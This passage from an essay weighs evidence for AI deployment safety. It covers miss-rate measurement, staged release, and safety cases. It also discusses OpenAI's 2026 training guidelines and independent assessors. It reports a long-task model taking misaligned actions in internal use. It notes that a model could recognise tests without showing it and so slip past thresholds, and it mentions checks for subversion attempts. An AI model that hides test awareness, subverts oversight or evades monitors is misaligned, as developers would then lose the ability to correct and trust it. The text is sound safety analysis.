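The paper reports no error rates, on the grounds that they depend on the model. Those rates are the main evidence missing for a safety claim about a particular system. A hospital could insert known hazards into 300 realistic records and count how many reach a person's attention. If all 300 did, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate for hazards of that kind would be about 1%. The hospital should also have people review a random sample of high-scoring cases, as the shop does with unflagged answers.

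Human review can also weaken over time. Clegg and colleagues point out that an anaesthetist might assume the agents' combined checks had ruled out critical errors. A safety claim that relies on human review therefore needs a measurement of how well people detect errors while using the system under normal time pressure.

### Release in stages

The shop could first give the assistant to 1% of its customers, who would receive about 1,000 answers a month. A fault that affects 1 answer in 100 would almost certainly appear in the first month. A leak rate ten times the tolerance would probably go undetected that month, as it would in a test of 1,000 answers. At this pace, the shop would need 25 years to collect 300,000 answers.

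Staged release is better at limiting harm than at proving that a failure is rare. If the assistant leaked data at ten times the tolerated rate, it would do so about ten times a month when released to all customers, but only about once in ten months when released to 1% of them. The first customers are still at risk, so the shop should choose them carefully and make it easy for them to reach a person.

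OpenAI followed this approach in July 2026 with a model designed for long tasks. Limited internal use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed, and the company paused access. It added tests and a monitor that can stop a session and alert the user, then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low in severity.

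The early stage served its purpose by revealing the failures before wider release. The replay is weaker evidence because OpenAI built the safeguards after seeing those failures.

### Safety cases

None of these measures is sufficient alone, so someone has to explain how they work together. Companies in industries such as aviation and nuclear power do this in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

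The refund shop's safety case might start with the claim that wrong answers cost customers no more than $100,000 a month. That claim depends on at least four smaller ones: the failure rate is below 5%, a failure costs $20 on average, traffic stays at 100,000 answers a month, and any change to the assistant leads to a new test. The judge and the staff's labels support only the first of these, and refund records have to support the second.

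The structure makes missing evidence easier to find, although it adds no evidence itself. It also lets a critic challenge one step instead of the whole conclusion. If the judge misses most wrong answers about gifts, readers can see which claim fails and what depended on it.

Anthropic, which published sketches of possible safety cases in 2024, thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. It says a safety case should ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe. That bound has to come from claims about what the system can do and what would stop it, and each claim has its own uncertainty. Counting catastrophes in a test can't provide the bound, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave.

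In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

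The guidelines include measures against these gaps. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should set thresholds that block further progress, track whether models recognise tests, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and monitor training with a high detection rate. ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers should each be able to veto a training run, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody responds to a serious alarm in time.

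The automatic pause and the vetoes are useful because they work even when the safety case misjudges how likely a failure is. The blocking threshold is harder to rely on because it depends on measuring test recognition, and a model that recognises a test without showing it would stay below the threshold. The guidelines also cover only training, not internal or public use, so a company that deploys a chatbot can copy only the form of the argument, not its content.

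The AI commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because they rely on listing risks. This objection is strong for a very capable system, which may fail in ways nobody thought to list. It is much weaker for the refund assistant, which has two tools and can't pay out money, so the shop can come fairly close to listing everything the assistant could do.

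Outside reviewers can test whether a developer has judged its own safety case too generously. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine claims that include "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use". This is a zero-failure claim, so its strength depends on how many sessions the monitors covered and what share of attempts they would have detected. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects how well readers can assess that conclusion.
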